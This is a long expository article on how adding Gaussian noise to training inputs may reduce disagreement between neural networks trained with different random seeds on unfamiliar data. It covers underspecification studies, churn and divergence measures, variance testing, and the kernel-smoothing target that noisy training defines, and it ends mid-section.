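# Gaussian noise on training inputs and the predictability of neural networks on unfamiliar data

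## Why networks trained on the same data disagree on unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks of identical design, trained on identical data, can give nearly the same answers on familiar inputs and quite different answers on unfamiliar ones, because training involves random choices. Gaussian data augmentation may reduce this disagreement. The method adds small random numbers, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, to every training input and leaves the labels unchanged. Engineers have used it since about 1991, mostly to help networks generalise from limited data. The added noise smooths the function that a network learns, and there is a mathematical argument that this should reduce the effect of the random choices. Few experiments have tested the argument directly, and some related results are evidence against it.

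### Fitting a function to points

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. Training starts from random weights, then goes through the training examples in random order, a few at a time, adjusting the weights to move the outputs closer to the correct labels. A single number, the seed, determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. A run is one complete training from one seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights.

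Whether that matters depends on how much freedom the data leave. Take three training points: (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The parabola y = x² passes through all of them, and so does every curve of the form

y = x² + c·x(x² − 1),

whatever the number c, because the added term is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Suppose that three runs settle on c = −0.1, c = 0 and c = 0.1. Between −1 and 1 the outer two curves stay within 0.04 of the parabola, so a test on fresh points from that range, with a little measurement error, would rate all three runs as equally good. At x = 3 they give 6.6, 9 and 11.4. Nothing in the three training points favours one of those values over another.

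Real networks do not fit cubics, and their training procedures favour some functions over others, which leaves fewer functions that a network might learn. The random seed determines which of those it learns.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the network trained on. It may lie in a gap between training points, or it may be a corrupted copy of something familiar, like a blurred photograph. It may come from another source, such as a camera not owned by the hospital that supplied the training data, or it may be far from all the training data, as x = 3 is in the example above. These situations are very different, and a method that helps in one may not help in the others.

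### Underspecification

Many different functions fit the training data equally well, which is usually called underspecification. The standard reference is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a large study led by Alexander D'Amour and Katherine Heller at Google. In the journal version, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training pipeline underspecified when it "can return many distinct predictors with equivalently strong test performance". They measure test performance on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that the trainer set aside.

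One of the study's illustrations uses an epidemic model instead of a neural network. In the textbook version, the number of infected people at first grows like exp((β − 1/D)t), where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long an infection lasts. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days gives the same early growth as β = 0.4 and D = 5, so a forecaster who fits the early weeks perfectly could arrive at either pair. About 30 per cent of the population is ill at the peak with the first pair, and about 15 per cent with the second.

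D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older and better-known kind of failure, a structural mismatch between the training data and the setting where the model is used. If a misleading cue fits the training data better than a good one, every run learns it and fails in the same way, so retraining with a new seed doesn't help. In an underspecified problem, a good cue and a bad one fit the training data equally well, so a new seed may change the model's behaviour a great deal.

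*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of telling birds from cars in photographs. The bird photographs mostly show nature in the background and the car photographs mostly show cities, so a network can often label them correctly from either the object or the background. The background is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails where people use the network, for example on a bird in a street. If both cues predict the training labels equally well, accuracy on more photographs of the same kind cannot show which one the network relies on. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, this accuracy cannot be used to choose the network that will do best on other kinds of data.

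*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment with fifty image classifiers of a common design, ResNet-50, trained on the same data with the same procedure but different random seeds. The fifty had nearly equal accuracy on the standard test photographs of ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled images. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur to those same photographs, and on some corruptions the networks' accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more than it had on the clean images. A network's rank on one corruption also poorly predicted its rank on another. A larger model pre-trained on far more data, 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when only the seed for the last stage of training varied.

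Two networks can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* therefore also reports how often networks from two training runs gave different labels to the same image, a quantity often called churn. The rate was 0.160 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, or about one image in six, and 0.509 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in odd positions and settings.

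Some of that rise probably comes from ObjectNet's difficulty, since two networks that are both often wrong can make different mistakes. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) tried to separate the two causes in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, a more recent study of speech recognition. They adapted a pre-trained speech model six times, with a different seed each time, on 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. On held-out LibriSpeech recordings, the runs' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, another collection of recordings, they spread over 8.57 points, and the run that did best on LibriSpeech did worst.

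To allow for difficulty, Ginjala and colleagues divided the standard deviation across seeds by the mean error rate on each test set. The result was 1.1 per cent on the easy LibriSpeech set, 4.7 per cent on the hard one and 18.6 per cent on Common Voice. So difficulty explains part of the rise, and the change of source explains most of it. All six runs began from the same weights, so random initialisation did not cause the spread. The most likely cause is the order of the training data. Six runs give only a rough idea of the size of such a spread, but a gap between 0.04 and 8.57 is hard to attribute to chance.

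### Different rules, different goals

Runs can differ in kind, not only by degrees as in the examples so far. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly: "there are as many opening as closing brackets" and "the brackets nest properly". Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on strings such as "))((())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets that don't nest properly.

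Most networks followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule. A small group went by the first bracket alone, a crude cue that they did not rely on for familiar strings. The 270 networks differed in depth and other settings as well as in seed. Depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had the most effect on which rule a network followed, but the seed also had an effect among networks with two or three layers. Weight decay made behaviour more consistent across runs, and it favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in networks with one or three layers. A technique that makes runs more consistent may therefore favour different answers in different networks.

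Networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, also disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Di Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze reliably went for the gem when the maze held a red line and a yellow gem instead. This looked like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) rebuilt the experiment in a simpler maze, which cut a training run from 40 hours to about 40 minutes, and repeated it many times.

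They tested each agent's competence and preference on 1,000 mazes it had not trained on. Competence was the average number of steps the agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. They found that an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted 80 per cent as a full preference.

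Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the first 100 agents took the gem, as before. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many agents went for the line while others still went for the gem, and they mostly stayed competent. This split seems to come from how computers store colour. A yellow pixel has high values in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. Which channel it uses is arbitrary and makes no difference until the colours change. A further 100 agents, trained on plain black backgrounds, split roughly evenly when choosing between a red and a green line, although many had no strong preference. That choice accounted for just over half of the variation in whether agents picked the yellow gem over the red line (an R² of 0.56).

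In the last experiment, 512 agents were trained to reach a white line, which shows up in all three colour channels, and each was tested on eleven pairs of new objects. Some behaviours appeared in only one agent. Agent-439, named after its seed, was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. Training only ten or a hundred agents would probably not have revealed this behaviour.

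This evidence calls for caution, partly because the maze is a toy and Ramanauskas and Şimşek themselves wonder whether it is varied enough for agents to learn anything general. They also searched a large table of results for oddities, and such a search will nearly always find some. The seed fixed the training mazes as well as the starting weights, so the agents did not train on exactly the same data. The split between the green line and the yellow gem does not depend on any of the rare cases, though, and it is the stronger finding.

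### The recipe

D'Amour and Heller list data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the data, among the possible remedies for underspecification, along with pre-training and building causal structure into the model. They do not single out Gaussian noise, which is about the simplest form of augmentation there is:

1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each input coordinate.
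2. Each time a training input x comes up, draw a fresh list ε of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one for each coordinate.
3. Train on x + σε in place of x, with the label unchanged.
4. When training is over, use the network on ordinary inputs without noise.

If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.05, most pixels change by less than a twentieth of the full range, and they change differently each time the network trains on the image. Redrawing the noise each time matters because adding it once and storing the result only makes the dataset slightly worse.

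Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, describes adding noise to training inputs and credits Sietsma and Dow (1991) with showing by experiment that it can improve generalisation. He explains informally that the noise will "smear out" each data point, making it hard for the network to fit individual points precisely. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, call the added noise "jitter" and observe that a network cannot simply memorise the training set if it never receives exactly the same input twice. They also note that the original data specify an output only at the training points, whereas noisy data specify one everywhere, which is relevant to disagreement between runs.

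### Three meanings of "predictable"

A claim that noise makes networks more predictable could mean that separate runs agree with one another, that someone can state the networks' behaviour in advance from the training data, or that the networks get the answer right. People easily confuse these meanings, and the experiments above show how much they can differ.

Runs can agree even when nobody predicted what they would agree on. The maze agents consistently chose the yellow gem over the red line, but the obvious explanation, that they preferred colour to shape, failed when the line was green. Researchers can also predict what each run will do when the runs disagree, if they can look inside the networks. Li and colleagues could usually tell from a network's internal activity on familiar strings which bracket rule it would apply to unfamiliar ones. Predicting from the data alone is more demanding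 than predicting what one trained network will do, because a single prediction can hold for every run only if the runs agree.

Networks can agree on an unfamiliar input without being right. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's output often drifts towards a constant, close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. A network trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs would give each a probability near 50%. This output can be predicted in advance, and separate training runs should produce roughly the same one, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what is in the picture.

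The main argument for adding Gaussian noise to training inputs is that it makes networks' outputs easier to predict and more consistent between runs. With noise, the training data and σ determine a single function that minimizes expected squared error. This function can in principle be calculated before training, and runs that come close to it must also come close to each other. Predictable, consistent outputs can still be wrong. If every bird in the training set sits in front of trees, the noisy copies show birds in front of trees too, so fifty runs may all give the same wrong answer for a pigeon in the street.

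## Measuring how much predictions depend on the random seed

To test whether Gaussian noise makes a particular network's predictions depend less on the random seed, an experimenter can train one group of networks with noise and another without it, varying the seed within each group, and compare how much the predictions vary. The comparison can mislead if the two groups differ in accuracy or if there are too few runs.

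### The procedure

1. Fix the training data and the recipe: the network's design, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and every other setting.
2. Train K runs that differ only in their seed.
3. Collect test inputs of each out-of-distribution kind, and keep the kinds apart.
4. Give every run the same test inputs, without noise, and compare the predictions input by input.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with noise on the training inputs, at one or more values of σ, and change nothing else.

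In *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) train networks repeatedly with a single recipe and the same training set, using fresh randomness for each run. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) calls the disagreement between networks trained this way "shared-sample disagreement" to distinguish it from disagreement between networks trained on different samples, which also reflects differences in the data.

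It helps to list the seeds before training starts, so that nobody can quietly drop a run with an inconvenient result. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two designs for an agent that navigates small maps, listed 30 seeds in advance and used them for both designs.

Ready-made test sets exist for corrupted inputs, such as CIFAR-10-C, which applies 18 types of corruption at five levels of severity to the test images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. A second dataset can supply inputs from another source. Inputs between training points have to be constructed. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) draws an ellipse through three data points and tests the network along it. For inputs far from the data, the experimenter can draw a line from one training input through another and continue well past it. The runs are compared only with each other,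 so the test inputs don't need labels and can include images with no correct label, such as a blend of a frog and a lorry.

Both groups must be tested on the same inputs. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), changing only which examples were in the test set shifted one method's churn by up to 5.6 percentage points.

Networks that sample their outputs, as language models usually do, need a further check because a single trained network can give different answers to the same input. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that evaluating the same network twice reproduced 74 to 81 per cent of the apparent disagreement between seeds.

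Results from this procedure apply only to the recipe fixed in step 1. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) considers it safe to use seeds to measure a model's sensitivity to them, but risky to declare one method better than another when only the seed was varied. If noise reduces seed-dependence at one learning rate, the effect still needs to be tested at others.

### The measures

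For a classifier, let pᵢ(x) be the list of class probabilities that run i gives for input x, and let ŷᵢ(x) be the class with the highest probability. Over N test inputs, the churn between runs i and j is

churn(i, j) = (number of inputs with ŷᵢ(x) ≠ ŷⱼ(x)) / N,

and their agreement is 1 − churn(i, j). K runs form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the usual summary is the average over all of them.

Churn registers only a change in the top class. If one run gives "cat" 51 per cent and "dog" 49, and another run reverses the figures, the input counts in full, although the runs barely differ. If one run gives "cat" 99 per cent and another gives it 55, the input doesn't count at all. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the whole lists of probabilities instead. For two lists p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

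JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p_c log(p_c/m_c) + ½ Σ q_c log(q_c/m_c),

where the sums run over the classes c. Identical lists give zero. The maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, occurs when the two lists have no class in common. The near-tie above scores 0.0002, and the pair with 99 and 55 per cent scores 0.17.

The divergence extends to K runs at once. Write H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c for the entropy of a list, a measure of how spread out it is, and p̄ for the average of the K lists. Then

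JSD = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ),

which is the part of the averaged prediction's uncertainty that comes from differences between runs. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports it next to churn for independently trained networks, since churn alone underestimates how much the learned functions differ.

*Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) compared churn and the Jensen-Shannon divergence as measures of disagreement among 19 image classifiers. It tested how well each measure could tell corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. At the highest severity of corruption, churn scored 79.5 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence 83.3. The classifiers had different designs, so the comparison shows how sensitive the measures are but does not measure the effect of seeds.

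Churn and divergence can move in opposite directions. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues prove in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) that two runs can choose different classes only if the distance between their probability lists exceeds the smaller of their leads. A run's lead is the gap between its top two probabilities. Noise might bring the lists closer but also shrink the leads. Suppose that two runs give "cat" 90 and 60 per cent without noise, and 52 and 49 per cent with it. The probabilities are much closer with noise, but the runs now choose different classes. An experiment on noise should therefore report both measures.

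For regression, where the output is a number, the natural measure is the output variance at an input x:

V(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (fₖ(x) − f̄(x))²,

where fₖ(x) is the output of run k and f̄(x) is the average over runs. It equals half the average squared difference between two runs. The three cubic curves in the previous section gave 6.6, 9 and 11.4 at x = 3, so V(3) = 5.76 and the standard deviation is 2.4. At x = 0.5, between training points, the standard deviation is only 0.0375. An average over both inputs would describe neither, which is why step 3 keeps the kinds of input apart.

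### Where the differences between runs come from

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a 32-layer image classifier, ResNet-32, on CIFAR-10 five times in each of several settings. When they held nothing fixed between runs, accuracy barely varied (91.66 ± 0.12 per cent), but churn, the share of photographs that two runs labelled differently, was 7.96 per cent.

They then removed the sources of randomness one at a time. Giving every run the same initial weights cut churn to 5.74 per cent. Using the same data order and the same random image alterations, but different initial weights, left it at 7.87 per cent. With all of these fixed, churn was exactly zero on ordinary processors but still 3.7 per cent on graphics processors, the chips commonly used to train large networks, because their arithmetic can give slightly different results each time. The weights of supposedly identical runs diverged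 within 100 training steps, so a fixed seed does not guarantee that a run can be repeated.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, examined the sources of randomness more thoroughly, with 100 runs for each. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 and varied one source at a time: initial weights, data order, random alterations to the images, or low-level arithmetic on the graphics processor. Every source produced almost the same churn, between 10.5 and 10.7 per cent, and varying all of them together also produced 10.7 per cent.

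To find out why, they looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They picked one weight at random and changed it by the smallest amount the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Churn was 10.6 per cent. In one pair of runs, the two networks' accuracies after three passes through the data were 41 and 31 per cent. Training magnifies any difference, however small, until the runs differ about as much as if they had started from unrelated weights. But linear models, which have no hidden layers, made identical predictions on the test set after the same change.

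Sharing the initial weights reduced churn by more than a quarter in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiments but made no difference in Summers and Dinneen's, possibly because the two studies used different networks and training settings. The safest way to measure seed-dependence is to let every source of randomness vary with the seed.

Gaussian data augmentation adds another source of randomness, the noise itself. If the result of Summers and Dinneen carries over, this should hardly increase the variation between runs, since changing a single bit already produces nearly all of it. Using the same seeds for runs with and without noise may also help less than it appears to, because the noise will soon cause each pair of runs to diverge.

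### Churn and accuracy

Two runs that both label an input correctly must agree on it. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so on every input with correct label y,

1[ŷ₁ ≠ ŷ₂] ≤ 1[ŷ₁ ≠ y] + 1[ŷ₂ ≠ y],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the test inputs gives

churn ≤ e₁ + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two runs' error rates. Bhojanapalli and colleagues give this proof in slightly different form. In their experiment, each run had an error rate of about 8.3 per cent, so churn could have been as high as 16.7 per cent. If the runs had made their mistakes independently, it would have been at least 15.3. The measured 7.96 means that they shared many of their mistakes.

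Regression has a similar limit. For an input with correct answer y,

(1/K) Σ (fₖ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/K) Σ (fₖ − f̄)²,

so the spread between runs, the last term, cannot exceed their average squared error.

This matters because noise often changes accuracy. If it cuts the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, the ceiling on churn falls from 20 to 10 per cent, and churn will probably fall too, even if the runs have no greater proportion of their mistakes in common than before. The same thing happens with other techniques. The figures below come from the 56-layer networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR. Weight decay penalises large weights, and co-distillation trains two networks side by side and penalises differences between their predicted probabilities.

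| Training method | Error rate | Churn | Churn as a share of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 31.4% | 32.2% | 51% |
| Weight decay | 26.7% | 26.8% | 50% |
| Weight decay and co-distillation | 23.4% | 17.7% | 38% |

Weight decay lowered churn by more than five percentage points, but its gain in accuracy could explain nearly all of that drop. Co-distillation made the runs' predictions agree more than its gain in accuracy could explain. Anyone claiming that noise reduces seed-dependence needs to show that noise does this too.

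*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) found the same link between accuracy and churn during training. Churn, averaged over ten runs, followed nearly the same curve as test error, and both fell as the training set grew. In the speech study by Ginjala and colleagues, one measure of unequal treatment, the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among accent groups, seemed to depend very strongly on the seed. Overall error accounted for 96 per cent of the variation between seeds.

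The cleanest remedy is to compare groups with equal accuracy, for example by stopping the more accurate group's training early. Dividing churn by its ceiling, as in the table, is a rougher alternative. The bound applies to each test set separately, so groups compared on blurred photographs need equal accuracy on those photographs, not just on clean ones. When inputs have no correct label, accuracy cannot be matched, and low churn is harder to interpret because a network that gives the same answer to every input also has no churn.

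### Spread of accuracy and disagreement on single inputs

Many studies train several runs and report how much their accuracy varies, which is different from churn. Suppose three runs each label ten photographs of cats and dogs. Run A gets photographs 1 and 2 wrong, run B gets 3 and 4 wrong, and run C gets 5 and 6 wrong. All three have an accuracy of 80 per cent, so their accuracy does not vary. But any two of them disagree on four of the ten photographs, so churn is 40 per cent, the highest value the bound allows.

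*Memory or a Clock?* treats a run's score on one test case as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the seed, an effect of the test case, an effect of the particular combination of seed and test case, and evaluation noise. The spread of accuracy mostly reflects the effect of the seed, which is whether some runs are better overall. Churn also reflects the effect of the combinations. In the example with cats and dogs, the combinations account for all the differences between runs.

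Real networks come close to that example. Summers and Dinneen trained an 18-layer network 20 times on ImageNet. Accuracy averaged 71.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, yet two runs disagreed on 20.7 per cent of the images. Even that small spread may overstate the real differences in quality between runs, because Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) attributes such spread mostly to the limited size of test sets.

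If one run classifies an input correctly and another doesn't, their predictions differ, so the churn between two runs is at least the difference between their error rates. Runs whose accuracy on shifted data varies widely must therefore disagree on some inputs, but runs with similar accuracy can also disagree.

Other properties can also vary far more than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a verifier could prove that small changes to an input would not change the prediction. The standard deviation across ten seeds was 28.8 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for accuracy in an earlier study of ImageNet classifiers.

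Banerjee and colleagues also consider accuracy and churn limited, because both ignore the scores behind the decisions. They compare the distribution of one run's scores over the test set with the average distribution across many runs. This reveals changes in confidence that churn misses. However, two runs could have the same distribution but assign the high scores to different inputs, so this method can supplement an input-by-input comparison but not replace it.

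### How many runs are needed

A standard deviation estimated from K runs has its own error. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, the relative error is about

1/√(2(K − 1)),

or 35 per cent for 5 runs and 13 per cent for 31. Summers and Dinneen's figures fit this rule: with 100 runs, they report a standard deviation of 0.26 points for accuracy with an error of 0.02, or 8 per cent, where the formula gives 7.

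The formula is unreliable with few runs. The University of York's *What is the standard error of the within-subject standard deviation, sw?* advises using it only above about 30 degrees of freedom (31 runs here) and otherwise calculating a range from the chi-squared distribution. The table gives that range and the smallest drop in standard deviation that would be significant in the test described below.

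| Runs in each group | Relative error | 95% range for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Smallest significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 0.60 to 2.87 | 60% |
| 10 | 24% | 0.69 to 1.83 | 44% |
| 31 | 13% | 0.80 to 1.34 | 26% |
| 100 | 7% | 0.88 to 1.16 | 15% |

More test inputs cannot make up for too few runs. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged one test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. This made the usual error bars for a single run nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22.

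Average churn is often easier to estimate than the spread of a single output, because it combines many inputs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues estimated it at 7.96 per cent, give or take 0.22, from only five runs. So few runs are enough when they differ in many small, unrelated ways. On out-of-distribution inputs, runs may instead fall into distinct groups, like the networks that followed either a counting rule or a nesting rule for brackets. Suppose that each run is equally likely to follow either rule, and that the rules conflict on every test string. True churn is then 50 per cent. Five runs may split three to two, which gives an estimate of 60 per cent, or four to one, which gives 40. About one time in sixteen, all five follow the same rule and the estimate is zero.

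### Testing whether noise reduced the variance

The standard tool for comparing two variances is the variance-ratio test, or F-test. Let s₀ be the standard deviation between runs without noise and s₁ the standard deviation with noise. The test statistic is

F = s₀² / s₁².

If the true variances are equal, F is usually near 1 and exceeds a certain critical value only 5 per cent of the time. Statistical tables list this critical value, which depends on the number of runs in each group minus one. An F above the critical value is evidence that noise reduced the variance.

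NIST's *Do two processes have the same standard deviation?*, a page from the US standards institute's handbook, compares an old assembly method with a new one. Eleven timings of the old method had a standard deviation of 4.91 minutes, and nine timings of the new one had 2.54. F is 3.74 and the critical value is 3.35, so the new method is significantly more consistent. In the University of Toronto's *Comparison of standard deviations*, each group has ten measurements and one standard deviation is 1.5 times the other. F is 2.25, below the critical value of 3.18, so the difference is not significant. With ten runs in each group, noise could therefore cut the standard deviation by a third and the reduction would still not be significant. Even a true reduction of the size in the table's last column would be significant only half the time.

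The F-test assumes normally distributed outputs and can give badly wrong results when they are not normal, for example when the outputs from different runs form separate clusters. The Brown–Forsythe test is more reliable in such cases. It replaces each output with its distance from the median of its group, then compares the groups' average distances.

Both tests need a single number from each run, such as the output on one chosen input. Churn is measured between two runs, and the pairs overlap, so the 45 pairs from ten runs don't give 45 independent values. One simple solution is to use each run in only one pair. Thirty runs without noise and thirty with noise then give 15 independent churn values each, and an ordinary test can compare the two averages. The same approach works for the Jensen-Shannon divergence and for squared differences in regression.

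## The function that noisy training inputs define

Gaussian noise turns each training input into a cloud of inputs that share one label. Each cloud thins out with distance, but its density never reaches zero, so the clouds overlap everywhere and a network may receive different labels at the same point. Under squared error, the best prediction at that point is the average of the labels, weighted by how often each one occurs there. The noise-averaged target is the function that gives this average at every point.

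### Deriving the target

Take n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. Each training step picks an example i at random and presents the input xᵢ + σε with the label yᵢ. The chance that a noisy copy of example i lands near a point x is proportional to

kᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / (2σ²)),

where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two points. Up to a constant factor, the expected squared error of a function f is therefore

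L(f) = ∫ Σᵢ kᵢ(x) (f(x) − yᵢ)² dx.

The value of f at one point affects the integrand only at that point, so each value can be chosen separately. Setting the derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives Σᵢ kᵢ(x)(f(x) − yᵢ) = 0, and hence

f*(x) = Σᵢ kᵢ(x) yᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ(x).

At each input, f* is a weighted average of the training labels, with more weight on nearby examples. The weights are positive and add up to one, so f* stays between the lowest and highest training labels. For a classifier whose labels are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, f* gives each class a probability equal to the total weight of its training examples. f* also minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

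Two training points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are enough to show how the target behaves. The formula simplifies to

f*(x) = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2x) / (2σ²))),

an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through ½ midway between the points. At x = 0.6 it gives 0.99995 for σ = 0.1 and 0.60 for σ = 0.5. So with little noise the target is almost a step, and the point at 0.6 simply takes the label of its nearer neighbour. With more noise, both neighbours count.

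The noise also moves the target away from the correct labels at the training points themselves. At x = 0, where the label is 0, the target for σ = 0.5 is 0.12, because some noisy copies of the other point, which has label 1, land there. A network that learned this target perfectly would therefore output 0.12 at that training point instead of 0.

### Kernel smoothing and vicinal risk

Nadaraya and Watson each proposed the formula in 1964, before it was used with neural networks, to estimate a smooth relationship from scattered data. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes the general method, in which a function called a kernel converts the distance to each training point into a weight, and a setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weights decrease with distance. Here the kernel is Gaussian, and the bandwidth is its standard deviation,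 σ.

Koistinen and Holmstrom showed in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise* (1991) that a network trained on noisy copies of the data tends towards the Nadaraya-Watson formula. Adding noise to the labels as well does not change this, as long as the label noise averages zero. In a longer analysis, *Using additive noise in back-propagation training* (1992), Holmstrom and Koistinen treated the noisy copies as samples from a kernel estimate of the distribution that produced the data. Webb studied the effect of noise with small σ in the same period, and Bishop credits him with the first correct expansion of the loss for that case.

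Koistinen and Holmstrom also compared ordinary training, training on ten noisy copies of each example, and the kernel formula without a network. They tested each method on two tasks. One was to recover a sine curve from noisy measurements, and the other was to separate two overlapping classes in four dimensions, where the best possible error rate is 11.6 per cent.

| Task | Network without noise | Network with noise | Kernel formula |
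|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curve, 40 examples (mean squared distance from the true curve) | 0.0218 | 0.0104 | 0.0045 |
| Two classes, 44 examples (error rate) | 28.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| Two classes, 176 examples (error rate) | 21.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |

Noise roughly halved the network's error on the sine curve, but the kernel formula halved it again. If the network had learned its target, the last two columns would be equal, so it was still some distance from that target. On the classification task, the network did better than the kernel formula, so there too it must have learned something other than its target.

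The noise also made results more consistent. With 44 examples, the standard deviation of the error rate over 25 repetitions fell from 5.4 to 1.8 percentage points. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much the predictions themselves varied, and the repetitions probably differed in their training data as well as their starting weights.

Chapelle, Weston and colleagues generalised this idea in *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2000). Ordinary training minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss at the training points. They proposed replacing each point with a distribution over its surroundings and minimising the average loss over those distributions, which they called the vicinal risk. *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* (2020) notes that when these distributions are Gaussian, this is equivalent to augmenting the training data with Gaussian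 noise.

Chapelle and colleagues point out that if the choice of function is completely unrestricted, minimising the empirical risk is hopeless, since a function can match every training label and do anything at all elsewhere. Minimising the vicinal risk still gives a definite and possibly good answer, which matters a great deal when comparing training runs with different seeds. For classification with Gaussian surroundings, the answer is the Parzen window classifier, which picks the class with the largest total weight at x.

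Chapelle and colleagues also distinguish between setting σ to zero and letting it shrink towards zero. Without noise (σ = 0) there is no unique solution, but there is one for every positive σ, and these solutions approach a definite limit as σ shrinks. Their example is a straight boundary between two classes. If one line separates the training examples perfectly, usually infinitely many do, and they all have the same training loss. They cite a proof by Tong and Koller that, as σ tends to zero, the line with the lowest vicinal risk tends to the one with the widest margin, which is the line that a support vector machine finds.

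### What this means for seeds

Without noise, the loss depends on f only at the n training inputs, so the random seed can affect the values of f elsewhere. In *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) attribute those values to the training algorithm, which seems to introduce "a bias that breaks the equivalence among all the models" that fit the data. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs makes the loss depend on f at every point, and a single function minimises it.

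The three curves from the first section, y = x² + c·x(x² − 1) with different values of c, show the difference. With noise added to the inputs, the expected squared error is lowest at c = 0 for every positive σ, because the training points and the parabola are symmetric about zero while the term with c is antisymmetric. Three runs that minimised this error would all predict 9 at x = 3, instead of 6.6, 9 and 11.4.

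That number comes partly from the restriction to cubics. An unrestricted function would follow the noise-averaged target, which at x = 3 is almost exactly 1, the label of the nearest training point. The runs agree with each other in both cases, but the value they agree on differs between the two.

There is also an exact relation between the loss and the distance from the target. If L now stands for the expected squared error per noisy input, then

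L(f) − L(f*) = average of (f(x) − f*(x))² over noisy inputs x.

The left-hand side is a run's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the minimum. Since (a − b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², the average squared difference between two runs is at most twice the sum of their excess losses. If both runs come within 0.01 of the minimum, the root-mean-square difference between their outputs is at most 0.2. This proof is the simplest form of the argument that noise reduces seed-dependence. But it bounds an average over noisy inputs, so it guarantees little at points the noise seldom reaches.

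### The conditions

Three conditions have to hold before runs can be expected to agree on the target.

The network must be flexible enough to represent this function. Bishop notes that the minimum of the squared error is the conditional average of the labels only if the model is "functionally rich enough". A more limited network may still have a single best function, as the family of cubics did, but nobody can calculate it from the data and σ alone. Or it may have several equally good ones, since a network's output is not a simple function of its weights.

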